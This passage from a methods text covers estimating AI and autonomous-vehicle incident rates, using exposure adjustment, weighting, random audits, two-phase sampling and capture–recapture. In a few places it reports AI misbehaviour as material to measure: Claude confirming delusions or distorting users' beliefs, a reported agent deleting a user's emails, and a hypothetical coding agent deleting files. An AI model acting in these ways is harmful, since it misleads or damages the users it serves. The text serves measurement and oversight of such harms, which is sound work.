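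Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers overall. Compared with drivers of new cars, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

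### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's cars have mostly driven in conditions that suit them. Quartz (2026) mentions the objection that they travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. The adjustment for place is important because human crash rates vary so much, with a benchmark for injury crashes of 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. These comparisons don't support conclusions about driving in snow or on country roads or motorways.

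The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco instead. Waymo's early driverless service crashed less often than those drivers and its competitor Cruise's crashed considerably more often, so one company's crash rate is a poor guide to another's.

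Driverless crashes injure people less often than human ones partly because many robotaxis are empty. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car without passengers. Among the driverless crashes he compared with human ones, somebody was hurt in 28% overall and in 44% of those with a passenger on board. The figure for human crashes was 66%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the 38-point gap. Empty cars reduce the number of people hurt, but that isn't evidence of better driving.

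The largest percentage reduction in Waymo's table is based on the fewest crashes. Waymo had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. These counts are enough to show a large reduction, but not to conclude much about deaths alone.

Other companies' rates remain unknown because they don't publish their mileage. For rear-end crashes, Jang used the number of times a car was struck in place of mileage, assuming that a car that drives more gets hit more. Self-driving cars struck another car 0.12 times for every time they were struck, compared with once for human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues' mileage-based figures give a similar ratio of 0.15 for Waymo, whose cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers and were hit from behind 40% less often. The 40% reduction also shows that how often a car is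 struck depends on more than how far it drives. In April, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require every company to report its monthly mileage by location.

### A trend across a change of rules

Mengesha and colleagues also used the federal crash data to estimate a trend. They counted 537 incidents over an estimated 57 million miles covered by self-driving cars in 2024, and 1,021 incidents over an estimated 187 million miles in 2025. The rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles, and they gave "Mitigating" a weight of 91%.

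The mileage for 2025 is less certain than this suggests. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the industry's total by scaling up Waymo's mileage according to its market share. For that share, they averaged Waymo's 49% of the industry's estimated miles and its 68% of crash reports. Using the 68% figure assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors, which an estimate of crash rates shouldn't assume. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 using 49% alone and about 7.5 using 68% alone, both below 9.4.

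The reporting rules also changed during the second year. From 16 June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report less severe crashes only if property damage exceeded a threshold, and in most cases it no longer asked several companies to report the same crash. The analysis doesn't adjust for this change. If 60% of the year's miles came after that date, the new rules would have had to remove about 70% of later reports to explain the whole fall. That share is high but not absurd, given that Teoh and colleagues considered 78% of earlier incidents too minor for a police report. Counting only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment would largely avoid the problem, because companies had to report those in both years.

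### Driver assistance and owners' own records

Reports are much less complete for driver-assistance software such as Tesla's, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to stay attentive. Companies have to report a crash with such software only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. The cars usually belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch.

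A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically will report more crashes than one that relies on complaints, even if its software is equally safe. When NHTSA first released the data, consumer complaints were the second-largest source of driver-assistance crash reports. The agency concluded that the figures could not be used to compare manufacturers.

Some Tesla owners pool their records in public trackers, entering the miles they drove with the software and each time they had to take over. Unlike complaints, these trackers have a denominator, but volunteers decide which drives to enter. Suppose every drive is 20 miles long and the driver has to take over on one drive in ten, or once every 200 miles. If owners enter every drive with a takeover and half of the others, the tracker will show one takeover every 110 miles.

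The bias in this example would cancel out in comparisons between software versions if owners' habits stayed the same. But if owners liked a new version enough to enter every drive, the distance between takeovers would appear to rise from 110 miles to 200 even if the software hadn't improved. Drivers also differ in how soon they take over, and few takeovers prevent a crash. A tracker can help owners notice a sudden deterioration, but its figures aren't comparable with Waymo's crash rates.

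### The insurers' index

Trout and colleagues extend the exposure adjustment to the most capable AI models as a group. Their report, which has contributors from insurance companies, AI companies and universities, combines several data series into an index of incidents and several others into an index of usage, then plots the ratio of the two over time. To check how much the result depends on particular series, they recalculate it with one series left out and then with two.

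Leaving out one source is a sensible test, but it can't detect an error that all the series share. If press coverage of AI doubled the number of reported incidents in every source, the test wouldn't reveal it. Trout and colleagues discuss the biases of the incident index separately from those of the usage index, and also ask whether the ratio measures what it is supposed to. The separation is useful because more complete reporting makes AI look more dangerous, while a usage index that grows faster than real use makes it look safer.

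Spending can be a misleading measure of usage. Trout and colleagues report that companies' spending on the most capable models grew by over 300% in 2025, so it more than quadrupled. If incidents had tripled over the same period, incidents per dollar would have fallen by more than a quarter. But if the price of each task had also halved, usage would have grown more than eightfold, and incidents per task would have fallen by more than 60%.

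An index of this kind can show a trend, but an insurer needs an absolute rate for a particular customer to set a premium. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers pool incident data from their policyholders and work with model providers to track how much each policyholder uses AI. The incident and exposure data would then cover the same companies. But past rates could still understate the risk of many simultaneous losses, because three providers supply the models behind over 80% of deployments, and a fault in one provider's models could affect thousands of customers at once.

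## Correcting reports with a random sample

Dividing reports by exposure still leaves the reporting probability unknown. Analysts can try to correct for who reports by giving more weight to reports from the kinds of users who report least. They can also draw a random sample of conversations and check it for incidents. Weighting takes little extra work because it uses information a company usually already has, but it depends on an assumption that is often false for user feedback.

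### Weighting by user group

Weighting needs answers from unharmed users as well as harmed ones, such as replies to a question that a chatbot shows to everyone. Suppose 2 million teenagers and 8 million adults use a chatbot, and 80,000 people in each group say whether they suffered a particular harm last month. Among them, 800 teenagers and 80 adults say yes. The analyst then takes four steps:

1. Divide the users into groups, called cells. Here the cells are teenagers and adults.
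2. Compare the people who answered with the known population. Teenagers gave half of the answers but make up a fifth of the users.
3. Give each answer a weight equal to the number of users it represents. A teenager's answer counts for 25 users (2 million ÷ 80,000) and an adult's for 100.
4. Add up the weighted answers. This gives 800 × 25 + 80 × 100 = 28,000 harmed users, or 0.28% of the 10 million.

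Without weights, the estimate would have been 880 out of 160,000, or 0.55%. Statisticians call this method post-stratification:

estimated rate = sum over cells of (cell's share of all users × share harmed among the cell's answers)

Inverse-probability weighting applies the same idea to individuals. The analyst estimates each user's probability of answering, for example from age, country and hours of use, and divides by it:

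estimated rate = sum of (outcome ÷ probability of answering) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ probability of answering)

Both sums are over the people who answered, and the outcome is 1 for a person who was harmed and 0 otherwise. If the estimated probability is the share of each cell that answered, the two formulas give the same result. The second formula is more convenient when there are so many characteristics that most cells would be nearly empty.

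Both formulas are correct only if harmed and unharmed users in the same cell are equally likely to answer. Every kind of user must also have some chance of answering. If the voice version of a chatbot never shows the question, weighting cannot make up for the missing voice users.

### When harmed users answer more in every cell

The example of the chatbot with 100 million users, from the section on large samples, does not meet this condition, because harmed users were ten times as likely to answer as unharmed users. The table divides the users by country and age, with higher response rates in some cells than in others, but keeps the tenfold difference within each cell.

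| Cell | Users | True share harmed | Answers | Share harmed among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, under 25 | 10 million | 0.30% | 102,700 | 2.92% |
| US, 25 and over | 30 million | 0.10% | 151,350 | 0.99% |
| Elsewhere, under 25 | 20 million | 0.10% | 100,900 | 0.99% |
| Elsewhere, 25 and over | 40 million | 0.05% | 80,360 | 0.50% |
| All, unweighted | 100 million | 0.10% | 435,310 | 1.36% |
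| All, weighted | 100 million | 0.10% | 435,310 | 0.99% |

Young Americans gave 24% of the answers but make up only 10% of the users. Weighting corrects this imbalance and lowers the estimate from 1.36% to 0.99%. The estimate is still ten times too high, because in every cell the share harmed among respondents is about ten times the share among all users. Researchers can't detect this error from the answers alone, and weighting may even make the estimate look more trustworthy, because the weighted sample matches the population by country and age.

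Cells based on hours of use might work better. If heavy users suffer more harm and also answer more questions, these cells remove that part of the bias. Cells based on conversation topic may help for the same reason. But being harmed is itself a reason to answer, and user profiles don't show how strong that reason is.

Unharmed people rarely fill in complaint forms, so an analyst using complaint data needs to know the probability that an incident leads to a report. If teenagers report 2% of their incidents and adults report 10%, each valid report from a teenager represents 50 incidents and each one from an adult represents 10. The analyst can't work out either percentage from the number of teenagers who use the product.

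This problem matters in Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), a large study of volunteers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offered a browser extension called RegretsReporter that let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Of its 37,380 volunteers, only 1,662 sent any reports, for a total of 3,362. The extension also counted the videos each volunteer watched, whether or not they sent a report, so Mozilla could calculate the rate of reports per video watched.

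Volunteers reported 11.0 of every 10,000 videos in countries where English is the main language (95% interval 10.4 to 11.7) and 17.5 in other countries (16.8 to 18.3). Chance doesn't explain the gap, but a difference in readiness to report could. If volunteers in English-speaking countries reported 30% of the videos they regretted and volunteers elsewhere reported 48%, both groups would have regretted about 37 in every 10,000. Mozilla mentions cultural differences in reporting as a possible explanation, but thinks the data suggest a bigger problem outside English-speaking countries.

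Weighting the volunteers to match YouTube's audience by age and country wouldn't be enough to correct the reports, because people who install a tool for reporting bad videos are probably more alert to them than others of the same age and country. The volunteers also decided for themselves what counted as a regret. Research assistants judged that only about 12% of the reported videos should not be on YouTube or should not be recommended there.

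The assistants could have applied the same standard to a random sample of everything the volunteers watched if the extension had recorded it all. To protect privacy, it recorded only the number of videos watched, the videos that volunteers reported, and a short trail leading up to them.

### A random audit

Staff should draw the audit sample at random from the complete log of conversations. They must judge the conversations by the same definition of an incident used for the reports, and they should not know which ones users reported. Because users don't choose the sample, their readiness to complain can't bias it.

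Suppose reviewers find 20 harmful cases in 20,000 conversations drawn at random from one month. The estimated incident rate is 0.10%, with a 95% interval of about 0.06% to 0.15%. If the product had 100 million conversations that month, the estimate is about 100,000 incidents, with an interval of 61,000 to 154,000. If users sent in 5,000 verified reports, each about a different incident, they reported about 5% of incidents, with an interval of roughly 3% to 8%.

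Almost all of this uncertainty comes from having found only 20 cases. An audit four times as large would roughly halve the width of the interval for the rate. Dividing the 20 cases into groups makes the estimate for each group even less precise. If ten of them involved teenagers, the interval for teenagers alone would run from about 5 to 18 cases.

The audit already provides an incident rate, so the reporting share is mainly useful between audits. If verified reports rise to 7,500 the next month and the share is still 5%, there were about 150,000 incidents, with a range of 92,000 to 231,000. This works only if staff verify reports in the same way and the reporting probability has not changed. That probability can change after a news story, a redesign of the flag button, a launch in a new country or the release of a model whose mistakes are harder to notice.

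The share of incidents that users report can also change when the mix of incidents changes. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 incidents were serious, and users reported half of these but only about 4% of the mild ones. If serious incidents then double while mild ones stay the same, verified reports rise from 5,000 to 6,000. An analyst who still assumed that users report 5% of incidents would estimate 120,000 incidents instead of 102,000, and would not see that serious incidents had doubled. Estimating a separate share for each level of severity would avoid this, but it requires a larger audit.

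Better safety software can also lower the reporting share, because users can't report content that the software has already removed. When Facebook began publishing figures on hate speech, its software had found 23.6% of the hate speech the company removed. By 2021, that figure was over 97% (Facebook, 2021), so a reporting share from the early period would have been useless. The 97% doesn't measure how much hate speech remained, because it covers only what the company found.

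Facebook calls prevalence its most important metric. Prevalence is the share of views that showed content violating the company's rules. Staff estimate it by sampling views and labelling what each one showed, so a post seen a million times is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post seen once (Facebook, 2019). The sample also includes violations that neither software nor users had detected.

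Before reusing a reporting share, a company can test it with another audit. Suppose reports stay at 5,000 but the share has halved to 2.5%, so there are now 200,000 incidents. A second audit of 20,000 conversations would find about 40 cases instead of 20. With audits of this size, the difference would be statistically significant only about seven times in ten, so the company would often miss even a change this large.

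### Sampling more heavily where harm is likely

In a simple random audit, reviewers spend most of their effort on harmless conversations. In *two-phase sampling*, analysts first gather easy-to-collect information about a very large number of conversations, then use it to decide which ones to select for review at a higher rate. User reports can supply part of this information.

Sampling only the reported conversations more heavily would help little in the example, because 95% of the incidents are in unreported conversations. The company can instead train a classifier on the reported conversations to find similar ones. Suppose it marks 1 million of the 100 million conversations as high-risk. Reviewers still read 20,000 conversations in total, but divide them differently.

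| | High-risk conversations | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 million | 99 million |
| Reviewed | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Sampling probability | 1 in 200 | 1 in 6,600 |
| Incidents found | 400 | 3 |
| Estimated incidents | 400 × 200 = 80,000 | 3 × 6,600 = 19,800 |

Incidents make up 2% of the reviewed conversations, which is twenty times the true rate. The company can correct for this exactly by using inverse-probability weighting again, this time without guessing the sampling probabilities, because it chose them. Multiplying each incident by 200 or 6,600 gives a total of 99,800 incidents, or 0.10% of all conversations.

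The result is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of nearly 70,000 conversations. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the three incidents found among the other conversations. If reviewers had happened to find six there, the estimated total would have been 119,600. Incidents are rare in those conversations, but if the company stopped reviewing them, it would miss about 20,000 incidents, along with any new kind of failure that the software couldn't recognise.

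Pinterest has used a similar design every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates what share of views showed content that broke its rules. Its safety models give each post a risk score, and the chance that a post enters the sample depends on this score and on its number of views. A small constant in the formula keeps that chance above zero even for posts with a very low score. A language model then labels the sampled posts, and the company calculates:

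estimated prevalence = sum of (views of violating posts ÷ sampling probability) ÷ sum of (views of all sampled posts ÷ sampling probability)

In three policy areas, the share of violating posts was 6 to 11 times as high in samples Pinterest drew using both risk scores and views as in samples based on views alone. If the risk scores become less accurate, the estimates become less precise but not biased, because Pinterest still knows each post's probability of being drawn. When Pinterest changes the scoring model, it calculates prevalence with both the old and new scores to check that the results agree.

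Dobi and colleagues also compared prevalence with user reports that Pinterest had confirmed, and found only a weak correlation. They don't publish the coefficient or the absolute rates, which the company keeps confidential. Even so, the weak correlation is a reason not to treat confirmed reports as a measure of how often people encounter harmful content. They attribute under-reporting partly to users who don't report harmful content because they were looking for it.

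### Mistakes by reviewers

A random sample removes the bias from who reports, but reviewers can still misclassify conversations. If an analyst knows how often they do so, a standard formula corrects the rate:

corrected rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Sensitivity is the share of real incidents that reviewers recognise, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations they wrongly flag. If the measured rate is 0.10%, the sensitivity 80% and the false-positive rate 0.05%, the corrected rate is about 0.06%. If the false-positive rate is 0.10%, the corrected rate is zero, even though reviewers classify 99.9% of harmless conversations correctly.

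As with the posts about scheming, wrongly accepted cases are much easier to find than missed ones. If experts reread 2,000 of the other 19,980 conversations and find no incident, as many as 0.15% of those 19,980 could still contain one, which is more than the measured rate. A company can estimate sensitivity with less work by mixing known incidents into the reviewers' work and counting how many they recognise, provided the known incidents are as hard to recognise as ordinary ones.

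Meta may have two people review a sample, with a third deciding if they disagree. Pinterest sends a random sample of its language model's work to human reviewers. Dobi and colleagues report that daily changes in prevalence often come more from unclear rules, borderline cases and shifts in the topics of posts than from sampling error. Labelling more posts doesn't solve these problems.

### Very rare incidents

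If reviewers find no incidents in a random sample of 20,000 conversations, the rate is probably below 0.015%. In a product with 100 million conversations, there could still be almost 15,000 incidents. To find 20 cases of something that happens once in a million conversations, reviewers would have to check about 20 million. For violations that people rarely see, Meta therefore publishes only an upper limit. It warns that a change of a few hundredths of a percentage point in this limit may not reflect any real change.

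An audit of a rare problem can combine several months of data or concentrate on the relevant conversations. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, as OpenAI has estimated, a random sample of 20,000 users contains only about 30 of them. A company that wants to learn how its chatbot responds to such users would do better to search for these conversations with software and review a random sample of the results. It would also need to check a sample of the remaining conversations to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed.

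### Random and user-rated conversations at Anthropic

Anthropic has applied the same classifiers to random conversations and to conversations that users chose to rate. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which the company's chatbot, Claude, might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The random sample contained 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The rated set contained over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, each with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

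A small language model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In the random sample, 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000.

The first model kept 21.6% of 5,000 user-rated conversations that the researchers used to test it, compared with 7.35% of the random sample. The two sets may come from different periods, and passing this filter doesn't mean that a conversation was harmful. But a threefold difference is large enough that a rate from user-rated conversations shouldn't be applied to all conversations.

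The ratings were also a poor guide to risk. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, which they often regretted. We would expect this if people gave bad ratings only when they recognised the harm. A company that searched for these problems among thumbs-down ratings would therefore miss many of them.

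The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't conclude that Claude became more harmful, because the people giving feedback may have changed. For example, users may send less feedback about simple failures as models improve. If 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and the number of other ratings then falls from 950 to 450, the worrying share doubles from 5% to 10% without any change in harm.

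The researchers found that the rise also occurred within the topics where such conversations were most common, so a change in topics can't fully explain it. This check has the same weakness as weighting by country and age, since the users who gave feedback on relationship advice in late 2025 may have differed from those who did so a year earlier. A series of random samples could have resolved this uncertainty, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used rated ones for the trend.

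The random sample is so large that chance hardly affects the 0.076%, but classification errors could change it a lot. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, all from the 110,233 that passed the first filter. If the larger model wrongly rated just 1% of those 110,233 as severe, there would be about 1,100 false cases, almost the whole total. The filter also caused errors in the other direction, because in the test it removed about 12% of conversations with at least moderate signs of a problem.

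Sharma and colleagues compared the larger model's ratings with human ratings of 50 conversations. The ratings matched in 74% of cases and were at most one level apart in 96%. This is reasonable agreement, but 50 conversations are far too few to rule out a 1% error rate. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their results as precise estimates.

### Privacy and harm outside the transcript

Privacy makes these errors harder to measure. No one at Anthropic read the random conversations. Language models classified them and summarized groups of similar ones. The 50 conversations for the human check and the 5,000 for testing the filter came from users who had submitted a rating. The error rates therefore come from self-selected conversations and may differ for random ones. Asking randomly chosen users for permission to read their conversations would only partly solve this, because some would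 refuse, perhaps especially those with the most sensitive conversations.

Companies can protect privacy by deleting conversations on schedule and still compare one year with the next if they classify a random sample every month and keep only the counts. They would also need to set aside a small test set of conversations, with permission, to check whether a new classifier gives the same results as the old one.

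Some privacy rules exclude whole areas from an audit. Meta's prevalence figures cover the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for over 90% of views but leave out private messages, so sampling more public posts can't show how much abuse people receive in those messages.

A transcript also can't show everything that happens after a conversation. In the random sample, Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds, since people may act on bad advice and never return to tell the chatbot. They also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't track dependence that developed over months. Reviewers can miss deception as well, since they may believe an invented source unless they look it up.

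User reports can contain some of this missing information, such as what a person did after following the advice. Dai and colleagues note that a collection of all chats provides different insights than the reports people submit about their own experiences. An analyst who combines the two therefore has to make sure that they count the same kinds of incidents. If 1,000 of the 5,000 verified reports in the earlier example describe harm that became apparent only after the conversation, the audit could not have found those incidents. Only the other 4,000 reports should be compared with the 100,000 incidents from the audit, which lowers the reporting share from 5% to 4%.

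To measure harm that occurs after a conversation, a company could contact a random sample of users a few weeks later and ask what happened. But if only a few of them reply, they may not be representative of the rest. The Delphi–Facebook survey had this problem, although it also began with a random sample.

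## Estimating the unreported share from repeats and overlaps

Outsiders rarely have the conversation logs that a random audit requires. They may still be able to estimate how many incidents went unreported if they know how often the same incident was recorded more than once, either in one channel or on two separately compiled lists. If few incidents were recorded twice, many were probably never recorded. This reasoning depends on assumptions that AI data often violate.

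### Counting the reports after the first

City governments don't know whether a neighbourhood with few complaints has good streets or residents who seldom complain. Liu and colleagues describe a study that compared pothole complaints in Kansas City with scheduled road inspections and found that low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report poor street conditions.

Liu and colleagues themselves needed no inspections of this kind, because New York and Chicago record which complaints concern the same problem. In their model, residents report each problem independently of one another, at a constant average rate, for as long as it lasts. The first report proves that the problem exists, and later ones show how readily people report it:

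reporting rate = repeat reports ÷ total observed time after the first reports

The first report doesn't count towards the rate, because every problem in the data has one. Observation of each problem starts with that report and ends when the city inspects or repairs the problem, or after a fixed maximum time. The end may depend on reports that have already arrived, since cities respond sooner to problems with many complaints, but it must not depend on the next report. An analyst who always stopped just before the second report would never count a repeat and get a rate of zero.

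Suppose users have reported 200 different faults in a chatbot. After the first report of each, the analyst observed the faults for 1,000 days in total, summed across faults, and received 60 repeat reports. The reporting rate is therefore 0.06 per fault per day. If an update removes each fault after 10 days, the probability that nobody reports a given fault before then is e^(−0.06 × 10), or 55%. The 200 reported faults are the other 45%, which implies about 443 faults in total.

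Chance variation in the 60 repeats alone gives the estimate a range of about 370 to 540. The estimate depends at least as much on how long faults last. If they last 20 days, it falls to 286. If half last one day and the other half 19 days, the average is still 10 days but the estimate rises to 542, because users rarely have time to report the short ones. The analyst can't observe how long unreported faults lasted, and they may have lasted longer than reported ones if the company mainly fixes what users report.

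### Street trees and floods

The New York data contained 223,416 requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. Inspectors followed up 63% of them, and only those had information on duplicates. These requests covered about 99,000 separate problems, averaging 1.41 reports each. For Chicago, Liu and colleagues used 949,352 requests to the city's transport and water departments.

People reported hazardous trees about 3.3 times as fast as illegal damage to trees. For one type of hazardous tree, the average delay before the first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Reporting rates for similar problems differed by a factor of up to about three between smaller areas. People tended to report faster in New York neighbourhoods with denser populations, higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents. Chicago also had large differences between areas.

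Areas with more reported problems per tree had, if anything, slightly lower reporting rates, so a city that took a high count as a sign that residents report readily would have misjudged many neighbourhoods.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on damage from Tropical Storm Isaias, which reached New York on 4 August 2020. The parks department received 15,266 requests in one day, compared with about 200 on an average day. The researchers knew roughly when the damage had occurred, so they could compare actual reporting delays with their model's predictions. When they sorted the problems into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88, but the correlation for individual problems was only 0.20.

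The time of a first report depends largely on who happens to pass by, so the low individual correlation isn't a serious objection. The test supports using the method to compare groups, but it includes only problems that somebody reported, so it doesn't confirm any estimate of how many went unreported.

Estimates of the total are also more sensitive to the model than comparisons between areas are. Two-thirds of the reported tree problems fitted best into a class that could produce only one report. Some may have been personal requests that nobody else would repeat, or officials may have marked the spot as already reported. Liu and colleagues obtained similar comparisons between areas with and without this class, but including it would greatly change the estimated total in the chatbot example. If two-thirds of the 200 reported faults could have only one report, all 60 repeats would have come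 from the remaining third, at a rate of about 0.18 a day for each fault. If first reports arrived at that rate for every fault, only 17% of faults would have gone unreported, and the estimated total would fall from 443 to about 241.

*A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) relies on location instead of repeats. It uses reports from roughly the first four hours of a storm to estimate where New York streets flooded, then tests the estimates against later reports. Since floods often affect adjacent areas, an area without reports may well have flooded if its neighbours did. Products built on the same AI model could be treated as neighbours too. If users report a fault in four of five such products, the fifth may also have it.

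### Which AI failures have useful repeats

Liu and colleagues suggest that their method could work for software bugs that users report to a public code repository. A persistent fault in one version of an AI model is similar. Suppose a coding agent deletes files whenever a folder's name contains a space. Many users could run into it independently, and their reports would show how readily people report such faults.

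This calculation counts each fault as one incident, however many deletions it causes, so it estimates how many faults nobody has reported but not how many users lost files. Agent runs are also a better measure of observed time than days, because users of a popular product have more opportunities to report a fault.

A harmful answer in a private conversation usually has only one witness. If no incident can have a second report, the estimated reporting rate is zero and the estimated number of unreported incidents is infinite, whatever the product. Liu and colleagues exclude private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat, for a related reason. The few people who could report them probably talk to each other.

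Publicity causes the opposite error. If one viral post in the chatbot example prompted 90 extra reports of faults that users already knew about, the analyst would count 150 repeats instead of 60. The estimated rate would rise to 0.15 a day and the estimated total would fall from 443 to 257. In the scheming study, 112 posts described the deletion of one user's emails. That count reflects how far the story spread, not how often people post when an agent deletes their emails.

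Analysts can reduce this error by counting each user once per fault, as Liu and colleagues did where they could identify callers. They can also end the observation period when a post goes viral, provided they count that post and every earlier report.

The problem is harder when some faults are much easier to notice than others. Suppose 100 obvious faults each get 0.3 reports a day on average, 900 subtle ones each get 0.005, and every fault lasts 10 days. Users would report about 95 of the obvious faults and 44 of the subtle ones, but nearly all the repeats would be about obvious faults. An analyst who assumed a single reporting rate would estimate about 155 faults, although there were 1,000. Using separate rates for different kinds of fault would help, but only if the analyst can tell from the reports which faults are subtle and has enough repeat reports of them.

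### Counting incidents on two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them. They later catch a second sample and see how many fish have marks. *Capture–recapture* applies this idea to lists of incidents:

estimated total = incidents on list A × incidents on list B ÷ incidents on both lists

If list A has 120 incidents, list B has 90, and 36 are on both, then A contains 40% of the incidents on B. If A also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 120 ÷ 0.4 = 300. The two lists together contain 174 different incidents, so another 126 would be missing from both. Allowing only for chance, the range for the total is roughly 250 to 370.

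*Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) traces this formula to Petersen in 1896. The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on A does not make an incident more or less likely to be on B. The lists must also cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident.

Errors in matching can change the estimate considerably. If the analyst fails to recognise 12 of the 36 shared incidents, it rises from 300 to 450. False reports also raise it, because a hoax on one list seldom has a match on the other. If 30 of the 120 incidents on list A never happened and none of them is on B, the estimate should be 90 × 90 ÷ 36, or 225.

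A matching rule that suits a catalogue may therefore be wrong for this calculation. When Allmendinger and colleagues combined three AI incident databases, they instructed their language model to keep records separate unless they clearly described the same incident. They reasoned that leaving a duplicate was better than erasing an incident through a wrong match. In capture–recapture, the same caution would make the overlap too small and the estimated total too high.

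### When both lists miss the same incidents

Two teams that have no contact may still produce dependent lists, because some incidents are easier for everyone to find. In the following example, each list has a 60% chance of including each newsworthy incident and a 2% chance of including each of the others.

| | Newsworthy | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Expected on list A | 60 | 18 | 78 |
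| Expected on list B | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Expected on both | 36 | 0.4 | 36.4 |

The formula gives 78 × 78 ÷ 36.4, or about 167 incidents, but the true number is 1,000. The overlap is large because both lists contain most of the newsworthy incidents, not because each contains nearly half of all incidents.

Lists that specialise in different incidents produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Suppose 500 incidents occur in English and 500 in Chinese. One list contains 40% of the English incidents and 5% of the Chinese ones, and the other has these percentages reversed. Each list then has 225 incidents, 20 of which are on both, and the formula gives about 2,500 instead of the true 1,000.

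Here the analyst can correct the error by estimating each language separately. One list has 200 English incidents, the other has 25, and 10 are on both, which gives the correct total of 500. The Chinese calculation is the same. This method assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that the lists are independent among incidents with the same known characteristics. *drpop* (2021), which presents software for this kind of estimate, gives location as an example of such a characteristic.

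Separating incidents by newsworthiness is much less practical. Even if the analyst could classify them perfectly, an average of only 0.4 incidents out of the other 900 would appear on both lists. About 70% of the time, none would appear on both, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

### More lists and wider ranges

With three lists, an incident can appear in eight combinations, from all three lists to none. The analyst can count seven of these and has to estimate the last. A *log-linear model* lets each pair of lists be dependent, so it can allow for two databases that copy from each other. To estimate the missing number, it usually assumes that there is no three-way interaction, which means that the dependence between two lists is equally strong whether or not an incident is on the third. The missing number is then:

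missing from all three = on all three × only on A × only on B × only on C ÷ (only on A and B × only on A and C × only on B and C)

A third list with the same preference for newsworthy incidents would raise the estimate in the earlier example from 167 to about 277, still far below 1,000, because most of the incidents have little chance of appearing on any list. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that the assumption becomes difficult to interpret with more than three lists, and that no method can identify the total if the lists are irreparably dependent.

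Analysts can instead calculate a range. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) develops methods for cases where the analyst can state only limits on the dependence. For two lists, the dependence can be expressed as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of being on B for incidents on A with the odds for incidents not on A:

missing from both = odds ratio × only on A × only on B ÷ on both

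An odds ratio of 1 means the lists are independent. In the example with 300 incidents, 84 are only on A and 54 only on B, so with an odds ratio of 1 the formula gives the same 126 missing incidents as before. If the odds ratio is between 1 and 3, between 126 and 378 incidents are missing and the total is between 300 and 552.

Such a range shows uncertainty that a single estimate hides, but it can miss the true value if the limits on the odds ratio are too narrow. In the newsworthiness example, the true odds ratio is about 18, and few analysts would set a limit that high unless they already suspected that the lists missed most incidents. Analysts who know only that the dependence is positive can treat the usual estimate as a lower bound, provided that unmatched duplicates and false reports haven't inflated it.

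### Deaths in the Mediterranean

The closest comparison to AI incident data may be a database of migrant deaths at sea, which also combines news stories with other public sources. In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) studied 1,562 deadly incidents from 2014 to 2025 that the International Organization for Migration had recorded. They divided the sources for each incident into four lists: international organisations, governments, aid groups and the media.

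They expected these lists to be dependent, for example because journalists use government press releases. Their model therefore sorts incidents into hidden classes with different chances of appearing on each list, and allows reporting patterns to change over time. It estimates that there were between 2,170 and 2,952 deadly incidents and that the database contains 53% to 72% of them. The estimated share of deaths in the database is higher, at 62% to 81%, because incidents with more deaths were more likely to be recorded.

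All four lists come from the same team's records, which is a weakness. If staff heard of a shipwreck from a UN agency, they may not have noted every newspaper that also covered it. The data would then show too little overlap, and the estimate would tend to be too high. Zens and Sigman therefore interpret their result as the number of incidents missing from this database, assuming its staff found nearly everything the four kinds of source had reported. They also repeated the analysis with three and five lists to check how much the grouping affected the result.

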